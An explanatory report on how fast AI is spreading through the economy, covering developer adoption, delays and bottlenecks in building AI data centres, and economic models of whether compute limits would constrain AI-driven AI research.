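Programmers have adopted AI faster than most office workers. He and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which more than 70% of developers said they used AI every day. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a program to recognise AI-written code and ran it on more than 30 million commits. They estimate that AI writes 29% of American programmers' Python functions (small units of code).

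Estimates for the whole workforce are lower and older. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* cites a study which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. The study estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125–0.875%. At both ends of that range, AI raised output by a quarter during the hours when people used it, so the total gain was small mainly because they seldom used it. Since the study predates widespread use of coding agents, today's figure is probably higher.

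ChatGPT's user count, by contrast, reached 100 million in about two months, although it apparently took another year to reach 200 million. Many of those users ignored its most capable features. For almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose them on any given day. Use rose sharply when GPT-5 began to select the type of model automatically. This product change removed an obstacle that had looked like a slow-changing habit.

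An AI company's revenue can also grow much faster than its customers' output. At the company He and colleagues studied, developers' average monthly spending on one AI coding tool rose about twentyfold, from $42 in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Pull requests per developer rose only 1.7-fold over the same period, so spending on the tool per pull request rose from roughly $1.60 to $19. The higher spending still shows that this employer thought the tools were worth paying for.

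### Whether diffusion takes decades

In "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They distinguish four stages: the invention of new methods, innovation (the development of products), adoption (a person's or firm's decision to use a product), and diffusion. Narayanan's World Bank conference slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, give language models as an example of an invention and an AI code editor as an example of a product. Each stage has its own limits, so faster invention does not necessarily speed up the rest.

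One limit is safety. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis, so the developers had tested it with information that would arrive too late to be useful.

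Narayanan and Kapoor think change will be slow even where errors are less dangerous. Much of what employees know about their work is not written down, so developers may have to learn about each industry, or even each firm, separately. Firms also need time to change workflows and hiring, as they did when factories electrified. They expect regulation and the cost of experiments on people to slow progress even if AI systems become much better at improving themselves.

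The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario of very rapid AI progress, disagrees. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption and that cautious hospitals are the wrong place to measure it. Professionals already consult chatbots about treatment plans and legal work without waiting for their employers to approve a system. The group also argues that general-purpose AI fits easily into existing work, much as a lawyer can ask an assistant for help. If AI systems become far more capable, the group expects them to help overcome the remaining obstacles, including bureaucratic ones, though it accepts that factories will be harder to change than offices.

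The two sides cite very different figures for doctors' use of AI. The AI Futures Project refers to a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, cites an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. The surveys probably reached different doctors or asked about different uses, so neither figure is enough to establish how much doctors rely on AI. Both sides agree that many doctors now use it, but Narayanan and Kapoor say that much of this use is routine work such as transcribing notes, and that professional rules and the threat of lawsuits discourage riskier uses.

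Radiology supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that institutions can delay a technology for years, but it is a weaker test of the AI Futures Project's claim about general-purpose systems. A single model that could describe any scan would remove the need to switch between dozens of tools, though Medicare's requirement for a physician would remain.

The software company's experience partly supports both sides. The company didn't need a regulator's permission, and the share of pull requests it labelled as AI-authored rose from almost none to about 90% during the study. It replaced much of its human review within months, far faster than Narayanan and Kapoor's account of institutional change would suggest. But output took ten months to double, even with generous budgets, and the gains were small in older code.

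Part of the dispute is about whose adoption matters. The AI Futures Project cares most about AI companies, governments and armed forces, so it argues that slow adoption by the average firm would not prevent enormous effects. It cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI at least several times a week, and $800 million in contracts between the US Defense Department and four AI companies. The size of a contract is weak evidence of how much soldiers or officials use the product. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems begin to improve themselves recursively. Whether that happens depends on what limits AI research, which is a separate question.

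Slow effects so far do not prove that AI will follow the path of earlier technologies. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor, points out that the effects of an abnormal technology could also be gradual at first. A more useful test is whether better tools are closing the gap between work done and products delivered. Demirer and colleagues found that autocomplete raised releases by 10% and that agents working alongside programmers raised them by 20%. Multiplied together, these effects account for the whole 30% increase, so agents that work alone had added little to releases by early 2026. But these agents were the newest of the tools, and in He and colleagues' study the gain was still growing nine months after developers started using AI.

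## AI data centres: chips, memory, transformers and grid connections

The AI systems that write code and interpret scans run in data centres, which are buildings full of chips and the equipment to power and cool them. Companies usually describe a data centre's size by the power it draws. In November 2026 one of the largest, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 1,037 megawatts (MW) available for its computers, according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) by the research institute Epoch AI. The city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average.

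Developers need data centres to train new models and to run existing ones, so delays to these centres matter for both versions of the claim about AI.

### Stargate Abilene, from permit to power

OpenAI's Stargate programme is a $500 billion plan to build very large data centres, and its first site is in Abilene, Texas. Cleanview, a company that tracks data centres with satellite images and public records, follows the site from the first permit onward in *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*.

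OpenAI's partner Crusoe applied to build a 360 MW gas power plant on the site five months before OpenAI announced Stargate. Texas approved the plant six days later. Crusoe started the first two buildings in September 2024 and ordered 29 gas turbines over the following nine months. Thousands of people worked around the clock, and the buildings were operating within a year, faster than any others Cleanview has measured.

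Faults in the power and cooling equipment took the site offline for days at a time during its first winter. Crusoe began the third and fourth buildings in March 2025 and planned to finish them in a year, but they were still not online in June 2026. By November the site had about 824 MW for its computers.

Amazon began building at New Carlisle at about the same time and used power from the grid. It opened the first 500 MW in June 2025 and passed 1 GW in March 2026, when it had five times as much capacity as Abilene. Crusoe's chief executive puts the cost of its data centres at $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including the gas plants. A typical building without chips costs $9–11 billion per gigawatt. These are only two sites, and few utilities can offer a new customer a gigawatt within two years, so the grid may not usually be the quicker choice.

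### Lead times and the critical path

Developers have to order most of the electrical equipment long before they need it. Transformers change the voltage of the supply, and switchgear disconnects circuits when there is a fault. The figures below come from Cleanview, the energy-project data company Sightline Climate (2026), and *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), an article by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The transformer figures are Sightline's, taken from Zhou's summary of a Bloomberg article.

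| Step or component | Lead time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection, Northern Virginia | up to 7 years, formerly 2 | Cleanview |
| Grid connection, several large cities | 7–10 years | Knuhtsen and colleagues |
| Large gas turbines of the most efficient type | up to 7 years | Cleanview |
| Large transformers | up to 5 years; 24–30 months before 2020 | Zhou |
| Bushings for transformer tap changers | 3–5 years | Knuhtsen and colleagues |
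| Most other critical equipment | over 1 year | Knuhtsen and colleagues |
| Construction of a large data centre | 12–18 months | Sightline Climate |

Most of these figures are upper limits or quotations for new customers, so a typical project may wait less. The bushings are insulated fittings that make up a small part of a transformer, but the manufacturer cannot deliver it without them.

To see how these waits combine, suppose a developer orders everything on the day construction starts, and connecting the equipment takes no extra time. The building takes 18 months to construct and five more to fit out, close to the 150 days that Epoch AI assumes between a finished roof and first operation. The transformer takes 128 weeks, or about 29 months, and the grid connection takes four years.

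| Plan | Site opens in month |
|---|---|
| Original plan | 48 |
| Finish the building six months sooner | 48 |
| Replace the grid connection with a gas plant that takes 24 months | 29 |
| Use the gas plant and order the transformer a year before construction | 24 |

Faster construction saves no time in the original plan. The gas plant saves 19 months, and ordering the transformer early saves another five. After both changes, the date depends on when the gas plant is ready.

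A missing component can leave much more expensive equipment idle. Dir.bg's *Почти половината нови центрове за данни в САЩ са пред отлагане* (2026), a Bulgarian summary of the Bloomberg article, reports that transformers, batteries and circuit breakers make up less than 10% of a data centre's cost. If a gigawatt site costs $10 billion before the chips and the developer pays 8% interest, each month of delay costs about $67 million in interest. The developer therefore has good reason to pay far more than usual for a transformer that arrives on time.

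Chips can also force changes to the building. Core Scientific, which was preparing a site in Denton, Texas, blamed part of its delay on redesigning the infrastructure after problems with Nvidia's GB200 system. It later also blamed the weather. As in nuclear construction, a late change to one component created work on other parts of the project.

Memory costs have risen roughly fivefold since early 2025 and storage costs threefold, according to an analyst at the market research firm Omdia cited in TechRadar's *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 canceled or delayed*. The analyst attributes the increases to AI data centres crowding out consumer products.

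If AI companies are outbidding phone and laptop makers, the shortage raises the cost of their data centres more than it delays them. Smaller AI companies may not be able to afford the higher prices.

### Permits, pipelines and chillers

Project Jupiter, a Stargate site in New Mexico, shows how solving one problem can expose another. Its developers planned two gas-fired power systems and asked to cap their nitrogen oxide emissions at 248.90 and 249.97 tons a year, just below the 250-ton limit above which a much stricter permit applies. State officials calculated that the systems could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. They received about 7,155 public comments and postponed a decision from April to July 2026.

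Oracle, which is responsible for the site, then withdrew the turbine applications and proposed fuel cells that would emit about 37 tons. But the fuel cells would also run on gas, and the site had no pipeline. The state land office had already refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and in May the federal energy regulator began a full review of the pipeline's route. Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver the site in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues expect no power there until 2029.

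Other delays come from ordinary construction work. In March 2025 the developer of a data centre in New Jersey for the cloud company Nebius planned to finish its first 50 MW building in four months. Prefabricated sections helped the shell go up very quickly. Late deliveries then added two months, and the electrical and cooling equipment took much longer to install than the shell had taken to build. Satellite images from mid-December showed workers still installing the second set of chillers, which cool the water. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the building was complete in January or February 2026, after 10 or 11 months. This was more than twice the planned time but still very fast for the industry.

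*The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) reports that skilled workers are also scarce. Some companies pay unusually high wages and house workers at the site in Abilene. They are also buying more prefabricated equipment, which moves work into factories and reduces the number of electricians and pipefitters they need on site.

### The report that half of America's planned sites were in trouble

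In spring 2026 many news outlets reported that nearly half the US data centres planned for that year faced delay or cancellation. The claim began with a February report by Sightline, which covered data centres worldwide and did not say that half the projects had been cancelled.

Sightline tracked 777 data centres of more than 50 MW announced since 2024. About 140 of them, with at least 16 GW of capacity, were due to open in 2026, but only about 5 GW was under construction. The other 11 GW showed no progress beyond the announcement, and construction normally takes 12 to 18 months. Sightline concluded that 30–50% of the year's capacity was "unlikely to come online before year-end". It also noted that 26% of the capacity expected in 2025 had been late.

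On 1 April Bloomberg reported Sightline's data for the United States alone, where companies had announced about 12 GW of data centres for 2026 and a third of that capacity was under construction. Bloomberg linked the delays to a shortage of electrical equipment and to American dependence on Chinese suppliers. Within days, other outlets were reporting that half of the data centres had been delayed or cancelled, and some said that half had been cancelled.

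In these counts, a project is "planned" once a company has announced it and given a date, even if the company has no land, permits, power or money for it. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe a 5 GW Texas campus called Data City, whose first 300 MW was due in 2026. Satellite images showed no construction, and the developer's website had little on it except a contact button. Cleanview's *The World's Largest Planned Data Center Is Running Into Trouble* reports that Fermi America told investors it would generate 1 GW by the end of 2026 at a campus that would eventually reach 11 GW. The company later raised the eventual total to 17 GW, but had not begun its first buildings.

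Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that Sightline's list contains too many projects of this kind and misses many real ones. They say the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction for themselves. Over six months, SemiAnalysis changed its forecast of what the large cloud companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 by only about 1%, and its forecast for rented data centres by less than 5%. SemiAnalysis sells these forecasts and has an interest in discrediting a rival, but Cleanview's independent count also suggests that Sightline missed a lot. According to Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed* (2026), developers started 38 GW in the United States in the latest 12 months, twice as much as in the 12 months before, so they started about 19 GW in the year to autumn 2025. Some of that was due after 2026, but probably less than three-quarters.

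In Sightline's pessimistic case, where half of the 16 GW was delayed, 8 GW would still open in 2026. Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026) describes 16 GW as nearly triple the amount built in 2025, so a little under 6 GW was built that year. Opening 8 GW would therefore be an increase of roughly 40% over 2025.

Other estimates confirm that delays are common, though they measure different things. *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* (Tom's Hardware) reports that SynMax, a satellite data company, judged about 40% of American sites due in 2026 to be at risk of delay. The companies involved deny this. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) also reports that construction times have fallen by five months for projects that break ground. An insurance executive quoted in *AI wants electricity now. The electric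 grid needs years to catch up* (Osmonbekov, 2026) expects 50–60% of projects to miss the one or two years that companies hope for, though a project that misses this target can still be built faster than earlier ones.

Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, reported the 30–50% estimate again in July, attributing it to a firm called Currence. Currence's figures match Sightline's from February, including the 777 sites and the 5 GW under construction, so they do not show what happened in the first half of the year.

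The boom had continued by late November, although it was not yet clear exactly how much of the year's capacity would open on time. Cleanview counted 65 GW of data centre capacity operating in the United States and 58 GW under construction. InfoCom's *Ξεπέρασε το σύνολο του 2025 η ισχύς των data centers* (2026) cites a worldwide count by the research firm DatacenterHawk, in which the largest cloud companies' own capacity rose from 30 GW in 2025 to 39 GW in 2026. The vacancy rate in rented data centres fell from 3.5% to 1.8%, so customers were taking new space as fast as developers could finish it.

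Cleanview's figures also imply that construction takes longer than Sightline assumes. The 58 GW under construction is about as much as developers started in the previous two years. If few older projects remain unfinished, a typical building takes about two years to complete.

### Speculative requests and local opposition

Texas is the clearest example of how announcements can overstate future construction. In April 2026 ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, was assessing requests from large customers for more than 410 GW, over 87% of it for data centres. Record demand in Texas is about 85 GW. Knuhtsen and colleagues consider 311 GW of the requests "phantom" demand.

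A Texas law, Senate Bill 6, now requires applicants to prove that they control a site, pay at least $100,000 for a study, and accept terms for reducing their power use when the grid is short of power. Speculative requests have since begun to slow. When a speculative project drops out, it frees places in the queue without reducing what is likely to be built.

Political opposition could affect more serious projects from 2027. ABI Research's *2026 U.S. Midterm Elections to Slow New Data Center Construction* (2026) reports that more than 500 counties and municipalities restricted or banned data centres in 2026. The firm expects the 70 GW it counts as under construction to go ahead largely as planned, but considers 276 GW at the planning stage at risk. According to Cleanview, the nine states whose governor or governor-elect has promised or imposed a pause hold 41% of planned American capacity.

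Construction starts would fall well before the supply of compute did. They did fall from a record 11.7 GW in the second quarter of 2026 to 8.4 GW in the third, but developers started another 4.6 GW in October alone. Three very large buildings made up over a third of the October total, so a single month is weak evidence of the trend.

### Money, gas and flexible demand

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend over $650 billion on AI capacity in 2026, according to Zhou. Cleanview estimates that the data centres that developers started that year will cost about $1 trillion to build and equip.

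Buyers use some of this money to reserve places in manufacturers' queues. For on-site power systems, the advance payment is typically 10–15% of the price. This shortens the wait for a rich company and lengthens it for everyone behind it. Total supply grows only when manufacturers add capacity, and a new factory takes two or three years. Hitachi Energy announced a transformer plant in Virginia in September 2025 and does not expect to open it until 2028.

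Imports have helped sooner. American imports of high-power transformers from China rose from fewer than 1,500 in 2022 to more than 8,000 in 2025. This relieved the shortage but left the projects more exposed to trade disputes.

Some developers avoid slow steps. Elon Musk's company xAI put its first large data centre, Colossus, in a former appliance factory in Memphis. According to slides by the investment firm BOND, it was operating in 122 days, after others had told xAI to expect 24 months. The 122-day figure is xAI's own and excludes the years it took to build the factory. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reports that the company's next site, Colossus 2, reached 200 MW in six months, while comparable sites took about 15 months.

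Many developers now plan to generate their own electricity. In *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*, Cleanview expects American data centres with on-site power to reach 3 GW by the end of 2026. Another 10 GW could follow in 2027 if every project with a signed tenant keeps to its schedule, which Cleanview considers unlikely. Developers have also turned to substitutes for large turbines, each of which brought some relief until other buyers wanted it too. When large turbines sold out, developers bought smaller ones based on jet engines, and when lead times for those grew, they turned to ship engines and fuel cells.

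Data centres can also connect to the grid sooner if they agree to use less power when the grid is under strain. Utilities build grids for the hours of highest demand, so there is spare capacity most of the time. A data centre that shut down for 1% of the year would lose about 88 hours of work. Developers can pause a training run and resume it from a saved copy, but a company that serves customers around the clock would need spare computers elsewhere.

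### Measured growth and Epoch's earlier forecasts

Despite the delays, the record computing capacity of a single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024 (about 3.3-fold growth a year), according to Epoch AI.

Outsiders can now also check Epoch's forecasts for individual sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast that Colossus 2 would reach 1 GW in February 2026, Meta's Prometheus in May and Abilene in July. These forecasts cover all the power a facility uses, including cooling, whereas Epoch's later ranking covers only the power available to the computers. Abilene's 824 MW for computers would be about 1 GW in total if other equipment added a fifth, so it may have reached 1 GW by November. Epoch AI lists only 676 MW for Prometheus's computers, and other equipment would have to add almost half as much again to reach 1 GW, so Prometheus was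 probably at least several months late. Epoch's pages give both 946 MW and 1,246 MW for Colossus 2, so it is hard to say when it passed 1 GW.

A broader forecast from Epoch has held up well so far. In August 2024, Epoch estimated that developers could probably train a model using 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030, about 10,000 times the computation used for GPT-4. It considered electricity and chips the tightest limits, and discussed single campuses of 1 to 5 GW by the end of the decade. New Carlisle passed 1 GW almost four years early.

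The size of the training run is a harder target. A run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's by 2030 requires growth of about 3.7-fold a year from GPT-4's release in 2023. The largest single site has grown slightly more slowly. Developers could make up the difference by training for longer or linking several sites, but shortages of power, chips or money could still stop them in the remaining four years.

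### Whether the delays slowed AI systems

Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score, shows no slowdown in AI progress. Progress should have slowed if late data centres were already holding AI systems back. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, about 16 points a year. Epoch estimates the trend since 2024 at 14 to 15 points a year.

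This is good evidence that shortages had not stopped progress by September 2026, but they may still have slowed it. Nobody knows how fast the index would have risen if every site had opened on time. Developers may also have compensated for missing compute by improving their training methods or by giving customers less compute. The index measures what the best systems can do, so it would not show a shortage that mainly affected users.

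Delays reduce the rate of improvement only if they grow. If every data centre opens six months late, developers reach each level of compute six months late, but the time between levels stays the same. If projects instead slip by an extra three months for every year of planned progress, developers need 15 months to do what they had planned to do in 12. If the index depended only on compute, its rise would then slow from 15 points a year to 12.

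Any effect on AI models would also appear late. Cleanview notes that companies decided to build the data centres opening today about two years ago, and training a model there takes more time. The models of September 2026 therefore ran on sites that companies had planned in 2024 or earlier, before the worst of the transformer and turbine shortages. Delays to sites due in late 2026 could first affect models released in 2027 or 2028.

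### How slow investment would have to be

Delays in building data centres could also limit how much AI speeds up economic growth. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, ask whether AI that could replace human workers would make the world economy grow by 30% a year, roughly ten times its usual rate. One obstacle they consider is that people might not be able to build computers, factories and power plants fast enough.

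In their simplest model, output depends on workers and capital, and AI systems count as workers. A fixed share of output goes into making more of both. Technology does not improve, so all growth comes from accumulation. Growth exceeds 30% a year if

c ≤ 150,000 · s^(10/7)

Here c is the cost in dollars of an AI system that does one person's work, and s is the share of output that the economy invests. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate c at about $15,000, based on hardware prices and an estimate of how much computation the human brain performs. The economy then has to invest at least 20% of its output, an ordinary rate for a rich country. If the brain performs ten times as much computation, c is $150,000, and the economy would have to invest all its output. They accept that explosive growth looks unlikely in that case at 2023 hardware prices, but those prices were halving about every two and a half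 years.

They then add delays by letting the investment that takes effect each year be an average of past spending, with recent years counting most. They report that delays of a few years reduce growth only slightly. A short calculation suggests a larger effect. If g₀ is growth without delay, g is growth with it and T is the average delay in years, their assumption gives

g · (1 + gT) = g₀

as long as equipment does not wear out. An average delay of two years reduces growth from 30% to 21% a year, and a delay of five years reduces it to 16%. The longer delay matters more in a fast-growing economy because spending from five years ago is small beside today's output. Both results are still far above any rate the world economy has sustained, so the delay weakens explosive growth without restoring normal growth. If AI workers were cheap enough to give 60% without delay, a two-year delay would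 leave 35%. By the same model, that would require c to fall by about 63%, or less than four years of price declines at the earlier pace.

Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that delays would prevent explosive growth only if investment adjusted much more slowly than the economy grew. If the world could expand its physical capital by 30% a year, they see no reason to expect delays to prevent explosive growth. They point out that China sustained growth of around 10% a year and reached about 15% in its best years, so 30% would be double a rate that has already occurred. They expect AI to help with the building and think a shortage of capital is unlikely to be decisive. But China was catching up with countries that had already developed the technology, and it could buy machinery from them, while the world as a whole would have to build its own.

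The model also depends on AI that can replace people flexibly throughout the economy, including in physical work. The estimate of $15,000 leaves out the cost of robots and assumes that prices do not rise when everyone buys computers at once. Memory costs, for example, have risen fivefold since early 2025, though memory is only part of a computer's cost.

American data centres are already expanding faster than 30% a year. If developers finish the 58 GW under construction in two years, capacity will grow from 65 to 123 GW, or by about 38% a year. Data centres can grow this fast partly because they are still a small part of the economy and can draw electricians, transformers and turbines away from other uses. If every industry tried to grow that fast, the supply of electricians, transformers and turbines would have to grow at the same rate.

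## AI that does AI research: whether computing power and experiments hold it back

In Erdil and Besiroglu's growth model, the output of AI workers funds more computers, but the workers never design better AI. Real AI systems, however, already do some of the work of AI research. An AI system that can do research may remove obstacles to its own progress, which is the strongest reason to expect AI to develop differently from earlier technologies. For example, an electric motor could not redesign the factory around it, and a lithography machine could not improve its own light source.

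In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. This process, now usually called recursive self-improvement, would add to trends already under way. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, estimates that each year the compute a dollar buys grows about 1.5-fold, spending on AI hardware grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third. Together these raise "effective compute" about elevenfold a year.

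AI systems that do AI research would mainly speed up progress in algorithms. If they doubled its pace, better algorithms would contribute a ninefold gain each year instead of a threefold one, and effective compute would grow about 34-fold a year. A company could then run more AI researchers on the same chips, which would speed up the next round of research. Genewein and colleagues note that such growth normally meets limits long before it becomes infinite, but nobody knows where those limits are for AI research.

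The main objection is that researchers also have to test their ideas. A training method can seem good in theory and fail when someone trains a model with it, and every test uses chips and time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that only 10% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, while the rest went into experiments and other work that did not directly shape a released model. Research also needs data and people who can judge which ideas are worth testing.

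### More researchers with the same chips

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note from a group that studies the effects of advanced AI, Tom Davidson states the objection with a standard formula for production from two inputs:

Y = (a·L^r + (1 − a)·K^r)^(1/r)

Here Y is the speed at which AI software improves, L is research labour by people or AI, and K is compute for experiments. All three equal 1 today. The weight a measures how much labour matters at the starting point, and Davidson sets it at 0.5. The exponent r equals 1 − 1/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how well one input replaces the other.

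If r is negative, labour and compute are complements. As L grows without limit, L^r shrinks to zero, and with K still at 1 the speed approaches 0.5^(1/r). At r = −1 this limit is 2, so an unlimited supply of AI researchers would at most double the pace. As r approaches zero, the formula becomes Y = √(L·K), which has no upper limit, and a hundredfold rise in labour makes progress ten times as fast. The table gives the speed of progress relative to today if compute stays fixed.

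| r | σ | 100 times the labour | 100,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 6.0 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 7.7 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 316 | no limit |

Epoch AI has used an elasticity of 0.7, taken from a study of American manufacturing plants. This implies a limit of about six times today's speed. According to Davidson, economists' estimates of r for other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which imply limits from about 2 to 100 times today's speed.

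These limits also depend on a, which gets less attention than r. If companies spend their research budgets efficiently, a equals labour's share of the cost. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. With a at one third, the limit falls from 5.7 to 2.8 for r = −0.4, and from 32 to 7.6 for r = −0.2. Even if there were no limit, a hundredfold rise in labour would make progress less than five times as fast at this value of a.

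In practice, compute would keep growing. The world's AI computing capacity increases about 3.3-fold a year, and the ceiling in this formula rises in proportion to K. If compute for experiments grew at that rate, a ceiling of 5.7 would rise to about 19 after a year. But once labour was abundant, the supply of chips would set the pace of AI research, and delays in building data centres would slow it.

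### Evidence from four AI companies

Factories are a poor guide to AI laboratories, so Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, with data from 2014 to 2024. They start from an equation for how fast algorithms improve:

rate of improvement = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of existing algorithms, F is the production function above, and θ is a constant. The exponent φ measures whether past discoveries make further improvement easier or harder, and λ allows for waste when many researchers work in parallel.

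If σ is below 1 and compute is fixed, F has a ceiling. Growth can then become explosive only if φ is above 1, meaning ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. In that case, human researchers could cause an explosion by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires only that φ + λ exceed 1. Earlier research suggests this is possible, though the evidence is mixed.

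To estimate σ, they looked at how much research compute each company used per employee as compute became cheaper relative to wages:

ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant

H is the number of employees, w the average wage and p the price of compute. The result was σ = 2.58, which means that when the price of compute halves relative to wages, a company uses about six times as much compute per employee. Labour and compute would then be close substitutes, and a shortage of chips would not necessarily stop an intelligence explosion.

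Whitfill and Wu then replaced compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, and estimated σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value near zero would make labour and large experiments almost perfect complements.

The two estimates disagree because the price of a calculation fell while the price of a large experiment rose. The companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute. If they were buying calculations, they bought more as the price fell, as a firm does when it can replace one input with another. But their largest models grew so quickly that a test near full size became more expensive relative to wages. If they were buying large experiments, they paid the higher price because staff could not do the same job.

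The data cannot settle which description is right. Whitfill and Wu had one reported figure for how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024, and they assumed that research compute was a third of training compute at every company in every year. That assumption fixes the number of large experiments. The second calculation also controls for training compute, so it can detect only changes in the number of employees. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong.

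The first estimate is also uncertain. A different way of calculating the price of compute lowered the estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make the inputs mild complements. The data included only 27 observations, and many of the wages came from job advertisements and salary websites.

### Davidson's reply to the compute objection

Davidson thinks r is probably between −0.2 and 0, higher than most economic estimates. He points out that those estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas automated research could multiply labour by thousands. This is a good reason to distrust the estimates, but it does not show that the true value is higher.

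A better argument is that AI may provide better researchers as well as more of them. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every employee were as good as the best one. Studies of factories that hired more workers of the same kind cannot measure this effect. Better researchers might choose more informative experiments, stop failures early and learn more from small tests. The sixfold figure is only a guess from eight people, though, and it concerns talent within the human range.

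Davidson also argues that experiments are the scarce input, and that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If an algorithm needs half as much compute, a laboratory can run twice as many tests at the same level of capability. One objection is that only near-frontier tests matter, and that their number stays the same because the largest models grow too. He answers that the number of near-frontier tests has fallen considerably over the past ten years without slowing algorithmic progress.

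That record is hard to reconcile with the idea that large experiments always limit the pace of progress, but they could still become the bottleneck later. If good researchers were scarcer than large experiments over those ten years, losing some of the experiments would have done little damage. Once AI makes researchers abundant, the same loss could matter much more.

Evidence about the size of models also complicates his argument. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports research by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that algorithmic efficiency improved about 2.5-fold a year for models at the frontier but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some improvements therefore work much better in large models, and a cheap test may miss them. In an extreme case, capability C depends on algorithms A and training compute T as

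C = min(A, T) · T

Better algorithms raise capability only until A reaches T, after which it stays at T² until someone builds a larger computer. But researchers may have found methods that suit large models because companies were building large models. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that suit the machines they already had.

Davidson notes that estimates over longer periods tend to find weaker bottlenecks, perhaps because firms reorganise around whichever input is plentiful. American factories, for example, took several decades to reorganise around electric motors. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could redesign their own work in days or weeks. They could plan a new way of working that quickly, but they would still have to wait for experiments to show whether it was better.

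Despite compute bottlenecks, he puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10–40%. He defines this as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective compute in under a year without extra hardware. He also suggests that compute would hardly matter in the early stages if r is in his preferred range. The formula gives this suggestion less support, since with a thousand times today's labour, progress is 32 times as fast at r = 0 but only about 10 times as fast at r = −0.2.

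### What AI companies report about their own research

A shortage of human judgement could slow research even if chips were plentiful. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves out the compute needed for experiments and models research as a range of complementary tasks, some of which only people can do. In this model, making AI cheaper to run adds labour for tasks machines can already do, while making it more capable also reduces the number of tasks that need people.

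The share of research tasks left to humans can matter a great deal even when it is small. Suppose σ is 0.5, AI does 90% of the tasks in unlimited quantity, and all the human researchers move to the other 10%. Research output can then rise at most 100-fold. If AI learns to do 99% of the tasks, the limit rises to 10,000-fold.

By January 2026, AI systems were becoming an integral part of research at leading companies, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026). At Anthropic, Claude writes most of the code, and engineers now ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025, according to Fortune (2026). People still have to review that code, so research does not become eight times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*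 reports that the company compares this bottleneck to Amdahl's law.

Anthropic has also compared Claude's decisions in AI research with those of human researchers. The Mythos Preview model made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. This comparison comes closer to testing the judgement that research requires, but choosing well at one point in a project is easier than running the whole project. In recent tests by AI companies, models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but they often failed at complex debugging.

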